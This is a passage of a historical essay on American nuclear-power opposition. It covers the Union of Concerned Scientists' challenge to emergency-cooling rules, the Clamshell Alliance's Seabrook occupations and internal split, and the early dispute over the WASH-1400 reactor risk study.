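More papers came unofficially, many by post in unmarked envelopes. "The AEC leaks like a sieve," Cherry said. An AEC lawyer mistakenly gave Ford "Hints At Being a Witness", an advice sheet that told staff never to disagree with established policy.

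UCS had started from published reports, not leaks. An MIT physicist picked up some of them for Ford at Oak Ridge, and Ford collected others at AEC headquarters while he was there as a consultant on another subject. The civilian reactor programme was unclassified, so anyone could have asked for them. Ford and Kendall then visited the people who had written the reports, at Oak Ridge, in Idaho and at an AEC contractor in Ohio. By the time those people testified, the questioners knew roughly what they thought, and the AEC could hardly dismiss the witnesses' doubts as those of ignorant outsiders.

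The insiders took most of the risk. In January 1972 the AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post, and Colmar asked for a transfer. Curtis Haire, who managed nuclear safety research for the AEC's contractor in Idaho, lost that position after he testified, though his employer denied retaliating. Oak Ridge's staff fared better because the laboratory's director, Alvin Weinberg, wrote to the AEC's chairman, James Schlesinger, that he had told them to give their views fully, as Schlesinger had asked. But Weinberg could protect staff who had fallen out with Shaw only by moving them to a part of the laboratory that Shaw did not control.

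### Shaw, Ford and Kendall on the stand

Shaw's division paid for nearly all reactor safety research, and his laboratories sent him their reports before publishing them. On 4 April 1972 Haire testified that his laboratory had had to cut from its reports almost all discussion of what the semiscale tests meant for real cooling systems. The next day Cherry asked Shaw whether this was censorship. Shaw more or less accepted the word and added that reports should be factual, not speculative. Haire, back on the stand, said he believed the division wanted to avoid answering questions from the public.

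Ford then questioned Shaw, who had told the hearing that the Interim Criteria were adequate, that no important experimental data were missing and that he had written his testimony himself. Ford asked whether a formula in the criteria, for the rate at which heat leaves the fuel rods during the blowdown, described steady or rapidly changing conditions. The difference matters because conditions in a blowdown change from second to second. Shaw could not recall whether he had ever considered the question in those terms, or whether he had read the report the formula came from. When Ford asked which documents he had consulted for his testimony, Shaw could not name any and said he had relied on more than twenty years in the business.

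Ford then asked Shaw for the main experimental source on how fast rods cool as water rises around them. Shaw called that a detail. When Ford named the source, a test programme called FLECHT, Shaw thought he might have started it. *Nucleonics Week*, an industry trade newsletter, reported that the Intervenors had "verbally floored" Shaw.

The exchange showed that the official in charge of safety research had not mastered the evidence for his own testimony, though not that the formula was wrong. It still had a considerable effect on the AEC. On 20 April the same newsletter reported that Schlesinger was upset to learn how doubtful the scientific basis of the criteria was, after his staff had assured him it was sound.

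In August the industry had its turn to question the critics, who had submitted 300 pages of testimony. The board ruled that Ford could speak only to the parts he had written. Kendall therefore had to defend the technical analysis alone, although Ford had sat through the whole hearing and Kendall had not. An AEC staff member invited a *New York Times* reporter to watch Kendall fail. Westinghouse's lawyer, Barton Cowan, announced that he would test Kendall on twenty-four technical disciplines, but stopped after two. Kendall lasted almost two weeks without a serious setback.

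Cowan then asked whether there was any area of emergency cooling in which somebody knew more than Ford and Kendall. They answered that plenty of people did. Kendall said that the Oak Ridge experts knew enough but that "they are not heard", and that he and Ford were in a better position to speak freely. Ford described their job as helping those experts get past the bureaucracy. This modest position was shrewd because it answered the "instant expert" objection by giving up any claim to superior knowledge, and it made the AEC's treatment of its own staff the main issue.

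This also complicates the usual view of UCS as the moderate wing of the opposition. In this hearing the moderates were people like Cottrell and Weinberg, who wanted better experiments and a say in drafting the rules. UCS was more radical than they were. Its publicity and lawyers got them the attention that their own letters to headquarters had not.

### The rule of December 1973

In their closing statements, three of the four manufacturers argued that the Interim Criteria were too strict, while the fourth, General Electric, said it could accept them. Ford and Kendall argued that there was too little experimental knowledge to justify any criteria of this kind, and that the AEC had no basis for licensing any water-cooled reactors. The AEC's staff proposed tightening the criteria modestly. On 28 December 1973 the commissioners essentially adopted the staff's version, which later became section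 50.46 of the federal reactor regulations.

| What the calculation must show | Interim Criteria, June 1971 | Final rule, December 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Hottest point of the cladding | No more than 2,300°F (1,260°C) | No more than 2,200°F (1,204°C) |
| Depth to which steam may oxidise the cladding at any point | No figure; water must cool the cladding before it turns brittle | 17 per cent of its thickness |
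| Share of all the cladding that may react with steam or water | 1 per cent | 1 per cent |

Both sets of rules also required that the core stay in a shape that water could cool and that cooling continue for as long as necessary. The oxidation limit set a numerical safeguard against the brittleness that had worried Oak Ridge. All of these limits applied to calculated results, so a hundred degrees meant little unless the calculation was sound. The rule therefore included Appendix K, which told manufacturers how to do the calculation and which cautious assumptions to make.

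Kendall had called the staff's changes largely "cosmetic". The staff had speculated that some reactors might have to run as much as 20 per cent below full power until their owners upgraded the cooling systems, but others doubted that any would have to. UCS had most wanted a halt to licensing, and it didn't get one even for the length of the hearing. In the autumn of 1972, with witnesses still to come, the AEC told its local boards to disregard the cooling issue and go ahead with seventeen new plants. The Intervenors had agreed to move the issue out of the local cases, and now they could no longer raise it there. Kendall concluded that the national hearing had mainly served to keep the issue away from individual plants during the crucial years.

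Environmental Law Reporter's *Injunction Sought Against Operation of Twenty Nuclear Power Plants* (1973) describes a suit by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth to stop the operation of twenty plants that the AEC had licensed under the Interim Criteria. A district court dismissed the suit, the AEC refused a petition for the same relief, and in 1975 a federal appeals court upheld the AEC's refusal.

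The opinion in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), printed in Environmental Law Reporter, quotes the AEC's reply to the dissenting experts. The commissioners had written that the law required reasonable assurance, not a guarantee, and that none of the experts the petitioners relied on supported the drastic relief requested. They referred to "those few who have reservations about some aspect". "Few" does not match Rosen's majority or Rittenhouse's twenty-eight names, and Colmar at least had wanted reactors to run at lower power. But the commissioners were right that an expert could doubt the criteria without wanting twenty plants to close. The judges added that an agency would never dare to review its rules if it had to shut reactors whenever a witness criticised them.

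The LOFT tests, which began in 1978, showed that the calculations under Appendix K included a margin of caution. Walker writes that the cooling problems proved solvable with time and money. Neither side could have known this in 1973, because the AEC had put off the experiments.

The laboratories gained more from the hearings than UCS did. In May 1972 Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee, Oak Ridge's home state, had tried to take safety research away from Shaw, but Schlesinger had backed Shaw. A year later a new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took it away from him and shortly afterwards demanded his resignation. The trade press reported safety researchers "dancing in the streets" in Idaho, and spending on their work rose sharply. The chapter on the hearing, which is sympathetic to UCS, attributes the reorganisation partly to pressure from the Intervenors and partly to the change of chairman. There is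 no good way to divide the credit further.

### What UCS had gained by 1974

Reporters now treated UCS as a source on the engineering as well as a party to the dispute. In the autumn of 1972 Ford and Kendall set out to publicize the hearing record. Robert Gillette of *Science* published a series of articles on the AEC's neglect of safety research. He reported that from 1965 to 1968 the agency had diverted or left unspent $12 million, 8.5 per cent of what Congress had voted for that research. The *New York Times* and other papers then began to cover the issue regularly. In May 1973 ABC broadcast an hour-long documentary that included interviews with Ford and Kendall alongside Shaw and several AEC commissioners.

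Other critics also began to rely on them. Nader had taken an interest in reactor safety in late 1971 but held back from the Intervenors until he had studied the issue. He joined Ford and Kendall in January 1973, after reading the hearing record and listening to their arguments, and from then on endorsed UCS positions in speeches and on television. In California, Ford and Kendall testified before the state legislature and the Public Utilities Commission. *Articles–Refereed Journals*, the anthropologist Gary Downey's list of publications, includes a 1986 paper on the Clamshell's organisational dilemmas and a 1988 paper on UCS and emergency cooling.

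Researchers at the AEC's laboratories had checked Kendall's numbers and talked to him openly, a strong sign of technical respect for an outsider. But Ford and Kendall's professional colleagues and the scientific societies contributed little of the roughly $200,000 the two had spent by the time of the final rule. Ford and Kendall raised much of the money themselves, and environmental groups such as the Sierra Club and the Audubon Society paid the costs of preparing the technical case. Respect for the analysis evidently did not make physicists in general want to back a campaign against licensing.

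UCS achieved least at Pilgrim, the plant where it had started. The appeals court upheld Pilgrim's operating licence on 10 June 1974, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974). UCS had argued, among other things, that the AEC should have weighed the costs and benefits of running the plant at reduced power in case stricter cooling rules required it. The judges held that this was too speculative because the AEC had not yet written the rules when it issued the licence.

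## The Seabrook occupations and the Clamshell split, 1974 to 1981

Early on 22 February 1974, eight weeks after the AEC adopted its final rule on emergency cooling, Sam Lovejoy brought down a 500-foot weather tower that Northeast Utilities had put up as the first stage of a planned nuclear plant. Lovejoy, who lived on a commune near Montague in western Massachusetts, flagged down the first car on the road, a police cruiser, and asked for a lift to the station, where he handed over a four-page typed statement. In the passage printed in *Letter from Sam Lovejoy*, he argued that communities have the same rights as individuals and that his own had to "seize back control" of itself.

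The prosecutor charged Lovejoy with destroying personal property, a felony that carried a five-year prison sentence. He defended himself at the trial that September and, according to NEPM's *50 years ago, act of civil disobedience in western Mass* (2024), called expert witnesses on the dangers of radiation. The judge acquitted him on a technicality because the tower was legally part of the land, and so real property rather than personal property. According to a column in Common Dreams (2013) that takes Lovejoy's side, a poll of the jurors showed they would have acquitted him anyway.

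One of the witnesses was John Gofman, who with Arthur Tamplin had made the 1969 cancer estimates that embarrassed the AEC. According to the Zinn Education Project's *This Day in History*, he testified that every plant produced thousands of pounds of waste plutonium, that people would have to guard it for a thousand generations or more, and that the industry's investors meant to get their money back whatever the consequences for the public. The historian Howard Zinn, testifying as an expert on civil disobedience, compared the toppling to the actions of Gandhi, Thoreau and the abolitionists. Neither man came from UCS. Most radiation specialists had disagreed with Gofman, and he had less standing in his field than Kendall had won at Oak Ridge.

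The acquittal did not protect other defendants, because the next prosecutor could pick the right charge. But Lovejoy had shown that a defendant could challenge nuclear power itself in a criminal court, which a licensing board would not have allowed. Northeast Utilities postponed the Montague plant indefinitely in 1976. Downey's *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity* (1986) mentions the postponement but does not attribute it to the toppled tower.

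The other model came from West Germany. In 1975, by Downey's account, 28,000 people forced their way onto the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl and occupied it for more than a year, after which the authorities gave up the plant. His source is a book by Anna Gyorgy, who lived on the same commune as Lovejoy, so this version comes from someone who hoped to repeat the occupation. The Clamshell learned from Wyhl that an occupation had to be large and that the occupiers had to stay. Its members wrote admiringly of Germans who had farmed the site and held their meetings there, but the occupiers at Seabrook never stayed longer than a weekend.

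### From 18 arrests to 1,400

Public Service Company of New Hampshire led the group of utilities that wanted to build two reactors at Seabrook, less than two miles from a crowded summer beach. In the spring of 1976 voters in several coastal towns, including Seabrook, rejected the plant at their annual town meetings. On 29 June the NRC's licensing board approved it anyway, over the dissent of a technical member who wanted a different site. The company started building on 7 July. *Taking Direct Action*, the Clamshell Alliance's own history, dates the group's founding to 18 July.

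The founders began cautiously. They asked two trainers from the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, to teach them nonviolence, and they limited the first occupation to New Hampshire residents. On 1 August 1976, 18 people walked down the railway line to the site, some carrying saplings to plant in a salt marsh that the company had begun to bulldoze. They refused to leave and went limp when the police arrested them. The Clamshell counted about 500 supporters that day. *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989*, a Swarthmore College case study in the Global Nonviolent Action Database, cites reports ranging from 200 to 600.

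Guy Chichester, a carpenter and Clamshell founder, had promised that if the police arrested 20 people, 200 would come back, and then 2,000. On 22 August about 180 people came back and stayed for about 75 minutes. Newspapers counted 179 arrests, while the Clamshell counted 180, including a minor whom the police had declined to hold. That night in a National Guard armory, the New Hampshire residents refused release without bail unless the state offered the same terms to everyone from out of state.

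The organisers then spent eight months preparing. Governor Meldrim Thomson and the *Manchester Union-Leader*, the state's largest newspaper, accused them of hiding violent and possibly communist plans. Clamshell members visited the governor and asked what he knew about anyone planning violence, and he had nothing to tell them.

On 30 April 1977 the occupiers reached the site from four directions, and the police let them in. They sat down in the construction car park to wait for arrest. When no arrests came, they pitched tents, dug latrines and held meetings. The Clamshell puts their number at 1,800, and the Swarthmore study at more than 2,000. Arrests began the next day, after several hundred people had gone home to their jobs. Downey counts 1,414 arrests and the Clamshell 1,415.

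The state sent the prisoners to five armories and several county jails and set bail, which most of them refused to pay. About half later paid or were released on a promise to return. More than 500 were still inside after thirteen days, at the state's expense, when Thomson gave in and let them go without bail. They had held energy workshops, dances and talent shows, and guardsmen judged one of the talent shows. Reporters covered all of it, and over the next twelve months activists elsewhere founded about three dozen similar alliances.

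NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, by a former member of the Clamshell's staff, says that Governor Thomson's handling of the early protests contributed to their success. Downey reports that some members argued civil disobedience had worked in 1977 only because the authorities made two mistakes, letting people onto the site and then setting high bail, and would not repeat them.

### Training, affinity groups and consensus

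Everyone who meant to risk arrest in 1977 had to attend a training session of five to seven hours. Trainees took turns playing the police and other opponents, to learn how they might react under pressure and how to talk to the people arresting them. They then joined affinity groups of 8 to 15 members, according to Clamshell Alliance's *Seabrook*, an account by participants. Each group had a medic, someone to deal with reporters, someone to watch for disrupters, and a supporter who stayed off the site to arrange food, transport and messages to employers. Each also had a spokesperson, or "spoke", who took its view to a meeting of all the groups' spokes, so that a crowd of strangers could make decisions without appointing leaders.

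Under consensus, a proposal passed only if nobody blocked it. Members could block over a "serious, principled" objection, or register a lesser one by stating reservations or standing aside. A Clamshell trainer told Downey's workshop that under majority rule he would try to convince an opponent, while under consensus he would try to accommodate the objection. The process suited the armories, where hundreds of people with a common grievance had nowhere else to go, but it suited a New England coalition much less well. On lesser matters, spokespersons from thirteen regions took the local groups' decisions to a monthly Coordinating Committee. Every new proposal had to go back to the local groups, so a decision took at least two months. Major issues waited for a congress, which met every few months.

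Participants recall giving all their plans to the police, the National Guard and the company. According to the Clamshell's fuller and more exact history, the organisers shared their plans with the state police but withheld the locations of the farms where people would camp and the exact routes of the marches. Their openness made the governor's talk of a secret plot hard to believe. It also made the group easy to watch, and in 1978 members learned that the company was tapping some activists' home phones and that state police were photographing people who came to committee meetings.

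### What the occupiers took from the experts

Downey attended Clamshell congresses in 1978 and 1979 as a researcher and later copied more than 300 pages of the group's files. He concluded that its case relied more on claims about hazards and costs than on any other kind of statement. Its basic complaint was the political one that industry and government were forcing nuclear power on people who had never agreed to it. That complaint was convincing only if the danger was real, and Downey argues that people in Western culture look to science to settle such questions.

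Soon after its founding, the Clamshell's study committees spent months on reactor accidents, meltdowns, low-level radiation, sabotage, transport, waste and costs. In 1977 the group published pamphlets with titles such as *Nuclear accidents: a look at the record* and *Nuclear economics: an invitation to ruin*. Almost every new local group began by learning the basic facts, so that members without technical training could argue with a neighbour or a police officer, as the organisers wanted.

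The committees borrowed selectively. According to Downey, their pamphlets and articles covered "virtually every reported worst-case scenario", along with any evidence the committees could find that the industry had hidden the facts. Ford and Kendall had also described worst cases, but they had to defend theirs under cross-examination. Pamphlet writers did not have to do this, so they could describe an accident without saying how unlikely it was. Downey does not say whose research the committees used, so it is unclear how much of it came from UCS.

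The legal opponents of Seabrook are easier to trace. Occupations usually followed a lawful rally, and the organisers invited speakers from the groups challenging the licence and doctors who talked about radiation. Even the Clamshell's name may have come from the litigation. Robert Backus, who represented the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League, writes in Clamshell Alliance's *Seacoast Anti-Pollution League* that the League's expert on marine invertebrates had predicted that the plant's cooling system would destroy billions of clam larvae. He says the Clamshell took its name from this testimony. The Clamshell's own history gives a different but compatible reason, solidarity with marine life and with the people who dug clams for a living.

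Protesters also supported the lawyers. Backus remembers coming out of a hearing in Manchester to find that protesters had formed a human chain around the building. They gave the lawyers an ovation and then paraded through the city. He called their support "unbelievable", so at least one moderate at Seabrook did not see the occupiers as a liability. He wrote this years later for the Clamshell's own website, and he was describing morale rather than any effect on the judges.

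The two sides also agreed that the NRC was biased towards approving reactors. Clamshell wrote in a 1977 pamphlet that legal opponents faced "a stacked regulatory deck". Backus compared fighting a reactor licence before the NRC to protesting against gambling before the Las Vegas city council. He kept litigating because a more experienced colleague thought an agency with hundreds of reactors to approve would have to refuse at least one to stay credible, and almost everyone thought Seabrook was the worst site.

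### What stopped work at the site

The NRC's permits for Seabrook went out of force in 1977 and again in 1978, both times because of the cooling system. The company planned to remove the plant's waste heat by drawing in sea water through a tunnel and returning it to the ocean 39°F (22°C) hotter. The alternative was evaporative cooling towers, which Time's *The Endless Seabrook Saga* priced at more than $60 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally required towers, but in 1975 John McGlennon, its administrator for New England, made an exception for Seabrook on condition that the company move the intake from 3,000 to 7,000 feet offshore.

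Backus had advised the League to try the EPA because he expected a fairer hearing there than at the NRC. The League asked for a formal EPA hearing, which ended in April 1976. In November McGlennon reversed himself, mainly because the company had to prove its system harmless and had not done so. The company could build the plant but could not operate it as designed. Later that month Lynch (1976) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had to decide whether to abandon a $2 billion project.

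The NRC had let construction begin on the assumption that the EPA approved of the cooling system. On 21 January 1977 the NRC's appeal board, which reviewed the licensing boards' decisions, voted two to one to suspend the permits. According to the chronology in Yankee Atomic Electric Company's *Comments on the "Immediate Effectiveness" Proposed Rule* (1980), the NRC's commissioners briefly put the suspension on hold, then upheld it but allowed some work already under way to be finished. The suspension lasted 169 days, from early February to 26 July 1977. When the occupiers arrived on 30 April to stop construction, the permits had been suspended for almost three months.

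The NRC's *Minutes of Closed Commission Adjudicatory Sessions for 1977* (1979) covers a meeting on 21 March 1977 at which the commissioners discussed a draft opinion upholding the suspension. The draft upheld it because nobody knew what the EPA would do next and nobody had yet found the site acceptable with cooling towers. In *New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit also attributed the suspension to the EPA's decisions.

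The August occupations could have swayed McGlennon, who reversed himself less than three months later, but the evidence before him had closed in the spring and no one in the dispute claimed that they had. Yankee Atomic, which did engineering work for Seabrook, had a motive to blame protesters. In 1980 it instead blamed McGlennon's regional office for contradicting itself on the same evidence.

Regulators lifted the halt they had imposed. Douglas Costle, President Carter's appointee as head of the EPA, overruled McGlennon in June 1977. The appeal board restored the permits in July, after a licensing board had rejected other possible sites in southern New England.

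The second halt is a harder case because a protest came just before it. In February 1978 the First Circuit threw out Costle's decision on procedural grounds because, according to *Time*, he had refused to let opponents cross-examine his panel of experts and had appointed none from outside the agency. Construction continued because a licensing board had meanwhile approved the site with cooling towers. In April the appeal board overturned that approval, and on 31 May the commissioners began considering whether the permits could stand. The Clamshell held its largest rally at Seabrook in the last week of June. A few days later several hundred of its members occupied the street outside the NRC's offices in Washington. On 30 June the commissioners voted two to one to suspend the permits from 21 July.

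The legal question had reached the commissioners a month before the rally, forced on them by two earlier rulings, so the timing of the order is weak evidence that the crowd mattered. The Clamshell's history describes the overlap with the Washington protest as a coincidence. The group's spokesman called the order a "limited victory" at the time, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Court Order Halts Seabrook Construction*. The protest may have made it harder for the commissioners to wait for the EPA, as the company wanted them to. No NRC document supports this, however, and *Time* reported a different pressure on them, accusations of needless delay.

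About 2,200 workers hurried to finish what they could before the deadline. When residents phoned to report blasting after it had passed, the NRC sent investigators, who found that the last charge had gone off at 11.48 a.m. on 21 July and that the company was obeying the order (NRC 1978). Costle approved the cooling system again on 4 August, and the NRC restored the permits five days later. In May 1979 the First Circuit rejected the League's remaining challenge to the cooling decision, and later that month it upheld the NRC's decision to stop looking at other sites. Yankee Atomic, which was not neutral, read the second opinion as nearly accusing the plant's opponents of bad faith.

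The lawyers had halted work twice, for about six months in total, but had not stopped it for good. Yankee Atomic put the cost of delay at $15 million a month, or about $90 million for the two halts. The occupations can have interrupted work for a weekend at most.

But the occupiers had a point about construction. Under the NRC's "immediate effectiveness" rule, a company could start building as soon as a licensing board approved its plant, while appeals continued. When the NRC later compared Seabrook with other sites, it counted only the cost of finishing the plant, so each month of building made Seabrook look cheaper. The First Circuit allowed this method but said it was troubled that it encouraged a company to spend as much as it could on its site before the review ended. Two NRC commissioners and a member of the appeal board told an internal study that ongoing construction had put pressure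 on them.

Yankee Atomic replied that these three had voted to suspend or keep suspending the permits eleven times between them, more than their colleagues, so the pressure could not have amounted to much. The votes don't prove that, because the officials who most wanted to stop the work may also have been the ones who minded most that it was going ahead. In one of their Seabrook decisions, in January 1978, the commissioners announced a review of the rule, and by 1980 they had suspended it for contested permits. That change came out of the lawsuits and hearings. The Clamshell had seen the same problem and responded by trying to stop construction directly.

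### The legal rally of June 1978

The Clamshell planned its fourth occupation for 24 June 1978 and hoped for 18,000 people. More than 5,000 had finished the training by May. But the company had put up tall fences, so occupiers could no longer walk in, and members disagreed about whether cutting a fence was violence. The committee in charge proposed letting each group decide for itself. Others objected to mixing tactics in one crowd.

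A few weeks before the date, the state's attorney general, Tom Rath, persuaded the governor to offer the site for a lawful three-day rally. According to the Clamshell's history, he timed the offer to exploit the group's internal divisions and slow decision-making. The Coordinating Committee answered with conditions that included an end to construction, and the state and the press took this as a refusal. Then local landowners who had promised campsites began to withdraw, saying they feared violence by the police, the occupiers or both. Some had received threats of retaliation. Without campsites, thousands of protesters would have had nowhere to assemble. The committee accepted Rath's offer without consulting all the local groups, because it had no time left to seek consensus and little hope of reaching it.

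About 20,000 people came to the lawful rally. The Clamshell cites the *New York Times* for that figure, while the former staff member writes of almost 20,000 and Downey of more than 20,000. Gofman, the paediatrician Benjamin Spock and the singers Pete Seeger and Jackson Browne were there. The governor's rival rally and clambake in Concord drew about 1,000. The lawful rally attracted many local residents who would never have joined in civil disobedience, so if the aim was to broaden support, the rally worked better than an occupation would have.

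Many members were nevertheless furious that the committee had broken the group's defining rule and that work at the plant continued. Critics complained of elitism and hinted that there were police agents in the group. Some formed a caucus called Clams for Democracy. Others, who became known as the action faction, wanted to stop accepting arrest and instead resist removal from the site without violence.

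### Two congresses and a fence

For the rest of 1978 the Clamshell sent a series of small groups, usually of 10 to 20 people, to protest at the site. In early 1979 hundreds of people tried and failed to block the delivery of a reactor vessel. The Clamshell's history gives 170 arrests, and an article in its newsletter that year gave 183.

At a congress in January 1979 members considered 55 proposals and passed none of them. Some wanted to dissolve the group. They agreed only to meet again, for "soul-searching" and reconciliation, and in March more than 150 members, with Downey present, spent a weekend at Worcester, Massachusetts. Most had concluded that they needed to settle how to make decisions before they could plan anything. Many arrived in favour of "creative consensus", in which an 80 per cent vote would settle a hopeless deadlock, but nobody could openly campaign for it because that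 would have violated the group's idea of proper process. Instead, they worked through every alternative until after midnight.

The final session ran for more than two hours. People worried that an 80 per cent threshold would let the group overrule 30 of those in the room. A "vibes-watcher", whose job was to monitor the mood, pointed out that 23 men and only 7 women had spoken. The group raised the proposed threshold to 90 per cent and adopted it by consensus after five objectors agreed not to block it. People cheered and hugged. But they had not addressed the question that divided them, and the new rule still let a small minority block decisions.

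The dispute over cutting the fence resumed in June, when a task force proposed that occupiers wear helmets and gas masks and cut their way in. Supporters said a serious occupation needed access to the site and cited the occupation at Wyhl. Opponents replied that cutting fences was violent, that protective gear would provoke the police, and that the plan would drive away local people. Neither side could reach the threshold for a decision. Rather than dissolve, the Clamshell agreed to endorse the occupation if the task force ran it as a separate organisation, which became the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. The new group decided by a 75 per cent vote.

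The Coalition called its first occupation for October 1979. By Downey's count, 3,000 people faced 400 police officers, who had taken off their badges. The police used water cannon, tear gas and in some cases clubs, and arrested nobody. According to the Clamshell's history, about 2,000 people came, pulled down fences and got onto the site before the police drove them out. Downey says the police kept them off it. In May 1980 the Coalition tried again, this time by sitting down and blocking the gates. About 1,800 people came, and 900 police turned them back without difficulty.

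The state had learned to avoid mass arrests. In 1977, holding prisoners in armories had brought the Clamshell two weeks of sympathetic news, and in October 1979 the police denied the Coalition similar coverage by arresting no one. The protesters had also changed, and some now carried wooden shields, bolt-cutters and grappling hooks. The former staff member thinks the state came out looking better than the demonstrators this time. New Hampshire also had a new governor, Hugh Gallen, a centrist Democrat who had won office largely by opposing higher electricity rates to pay for the plant, and he was much harder to cast as a villain than Thomson. No poll from the time tests the former staff member's judgement, but they have little reason to flatter the police.

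The split came at a bad moment. The accident at Three Mile Island in late March 1979, days after the Worcester congress, made reactors a national worry, and on 6 May more than 50,000 people rallied against nuclear power in Washington. In June the Clamshell's own rally, "Turning Tide", drew only several hundred people and left the organisation deeply in debt to its remaining active members. Some of them helped with a sit-in at the New York Stock Exchange on 29 October, the fiftieth anniversary of the 1929 crash, where police arrested more than 1,000 people. Downey says that SHAD, the New York alliance, organised the sit-in. According to the Clamshell's history, a national coalition of about 100 groups organised it, and the idea came from Renny Cushing, one of the Clamshell's founders.

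The sources also disagree about when the Clamshell ended. Downey writes that both groups had disbanded by the end of 1981. The Clamshell's last planned congress fell through early that year, after members at a meeting chose to hold it in a region that had sent nobody to that meeting. Members remember the group carrying on with smaller numbers through the 1980s, and protests at Seabrook revived as the plant neared its final licence. Downey's date marks the end of the regular meetings and of the large organisation he studied.

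### Barkan's and Downey's explanations

In 1979 the sociologist Steven Barkan published an explanation of the Clamshell's troubles as they stood in 1978, before the formal split. Downey summarises it in order to dispute it. Barkan argued that a protest group needs both public support and solidarity among its members. A group that can cause real disruption depends less on the public, because it can force concessions by itself. The Clamshell had skilled members but too few to threaten a power plant, so it had to choose tactics that the public would accept. Those tactics angered members who wanted to do more, which weakened solidarity.

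Downey thinks this gets the order wrong. The Clamshell posed little threat of disruption because it had ruled out the tactics that would have made it threatening. He observes that if 20,000 people had come to Seabrook willing to use bombs, they could have disrupted far more than a power plant. He thinks the group's understanding of itself explains why they would never have considered it. Members saw nuclear power as a way for a few people to dominate the rest, so the group had to stop the plant without dominating anyone, including its own members. Consensus and nonviolence served both aims in 1977. After that, the group had to choose between these two aims at each obstacle. Accepting the rally protected local support but sacrificed equality inside the group, while insisting on consensus protected equality but left the group unable to act.

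Barkan's account fits the summer of 1978 well. The Coordinating Committee accepted the rally because it was about to lose its local supporters, and it lost the members' trust as a result. The Coalition's experience also suggests that numbers mattered independently of ideals. It gave up consensus and a few people took over the planning, but it still could not get 3,000 protesters past 400 police and hold the ground.

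Downey explains better why the argument took the form it did. A group that cared only about public support would not have spent a weekend in Worcester debating whether the threshold should be 80, 85 or 90 per cent. He can also explain why the Coalition had no options left after May 1980, since it would not give up nonviolence either. But he had watched the meetings up close, which probably inclined him to look for causes there. Neither explanation gives much weight to the actions of the state and the company. Between 1977 and 1980 the state replaced an occupation with a legal rally and arrests with water cannon, and the company fenced the site. A more harmonious Clamshell would have faced the same obstacles.

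## The Union of Concerned Scientists from 1974 to Three Mile Island

While the Clamshell Alliance was organising its occupations, UCS was mostly disputing a government estimate of how likely reactor accidents were. The dispute began in 1974, two years before the Clamshell was founded. The NRC responded in January 1979, ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island.

### How WASH-1400 put a number on the risk

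In August 1972, while the cooling hearing was still going on, the AEC told its overseers in Congress that it had begun a study of reactor accidents. The NRC later said the purpose was to advise Congress on whether to renew or change the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 insurance law that limited the industry's liability. UCS thought the agency had a more pressing need for evidence to support its claim that serious accidents were "highly unlikely". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Proposed Statement of Policy Concerning Reactor Safety Study and Need for Rulemaking* (1978), a letter to the NRC from Ford and UCS's lawyer, Ellyn Weiss, pointed out that the AEC had been making this claim without any documented estimate. It quoted March 1972 notes by Stephen Hanauer, who had led the task force on emergency cooling, saying that all the agency could do while the study was in progress was "wave arms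 and talk loud". According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Hanauer also wondered whether the AEC dared to attempt the study "till we really know how".

The AEC gave the job to Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, where Kendall taught physics. His team took three years and spent millions of dollars. The AEC released a draft in August 1974, and in October 1975 the NRC published the final version, WASH-1400, which was nearly a foot thick.

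No commercial water-cooled reactor had ever melted down, so the team could not calculate the probability by dividing meltdowns by years of operation. Instead, it broke each possible accident into steps and found or judged a probability for each one. An event tree starts with one mishap, such as a broken pipe, and follows it forward. Wherever a safety system is supposed to act, the tree splits into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a cooling line that delivers no water, and works backwards to everything that could have caused it. If two open valves sit side by side, both have to close to stop the flow, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities of closing. If either of two faults would be enough to cause the failure, the analyst adds their probabilities.

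If an accident needs three independent failures, each with a one in a hundred chance, multiplying those chances gives a one in a million chance of all three. But a fire or an earthquake can disable several systems at once, and then the failures are not independent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Between the draft and the final version, a fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama on 22 March 1975 disabled all the emergency core-cooling systems on one reactor and most of those on another, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Ad Hoc Fire Protection at Nuclear Plants Not Good Enough*. Five and a half hours into the fire, operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves on the worse-hit reactor, and its only source of fresh water was a pump not designed for the purpose. Workers repaired the valves in time.

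Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, and thought that few meltdowns would kill many people. The NRC announced the final version in a press release, calling it a "soundly based and impressive work". It said that a person living near a nuclear plant had one chance in five billion per year of being killed by a reactor accident, and that fatal accidents from nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely than those from other human activities.

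### Four hundred times higher

UCS and the Sierra Club gave the AEC their joint reply to the draft in November 1974. Kendall wrote it with Sidney Moglewer, an operations research analyst at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. The reply put the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s at more than 400 times the study's figure, according to Gruss in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*. James MacKenzie, by then chairman of UCS, said that the aerospace industry had tried the same methods and found them unreliable. The critics also complained about how officials used the study, saying that in the summaries written for the public, the "restrictions, limitations and uncertainties have all dwindled and vanished".

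David Inglis, a physicist who had worked on the reply, added that people "whose bread and butter comes from the nuclear enterprise" had written the study. This may have been a reason to check their work, but it was not evidence of a mistake.

The complaint about the summaries held up much better than the factor of 400. Gruss does not say whether that factor applied to the likelihood of an accident, to the harm it would do, or to both. If it applied only to the likelihood of a meltdown, it implied about one meltdown for every 50 reactor-years. By 1978 the largest American reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, when that rate would have produced about six.

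Ford told Gruss that criticism of the study had weakened support in Congress for renewing the Price-Anderson Act, citing Congress's recent delay of its decision. Congress renewed the Act in 1975 anyway.

### Declarations and a resignation

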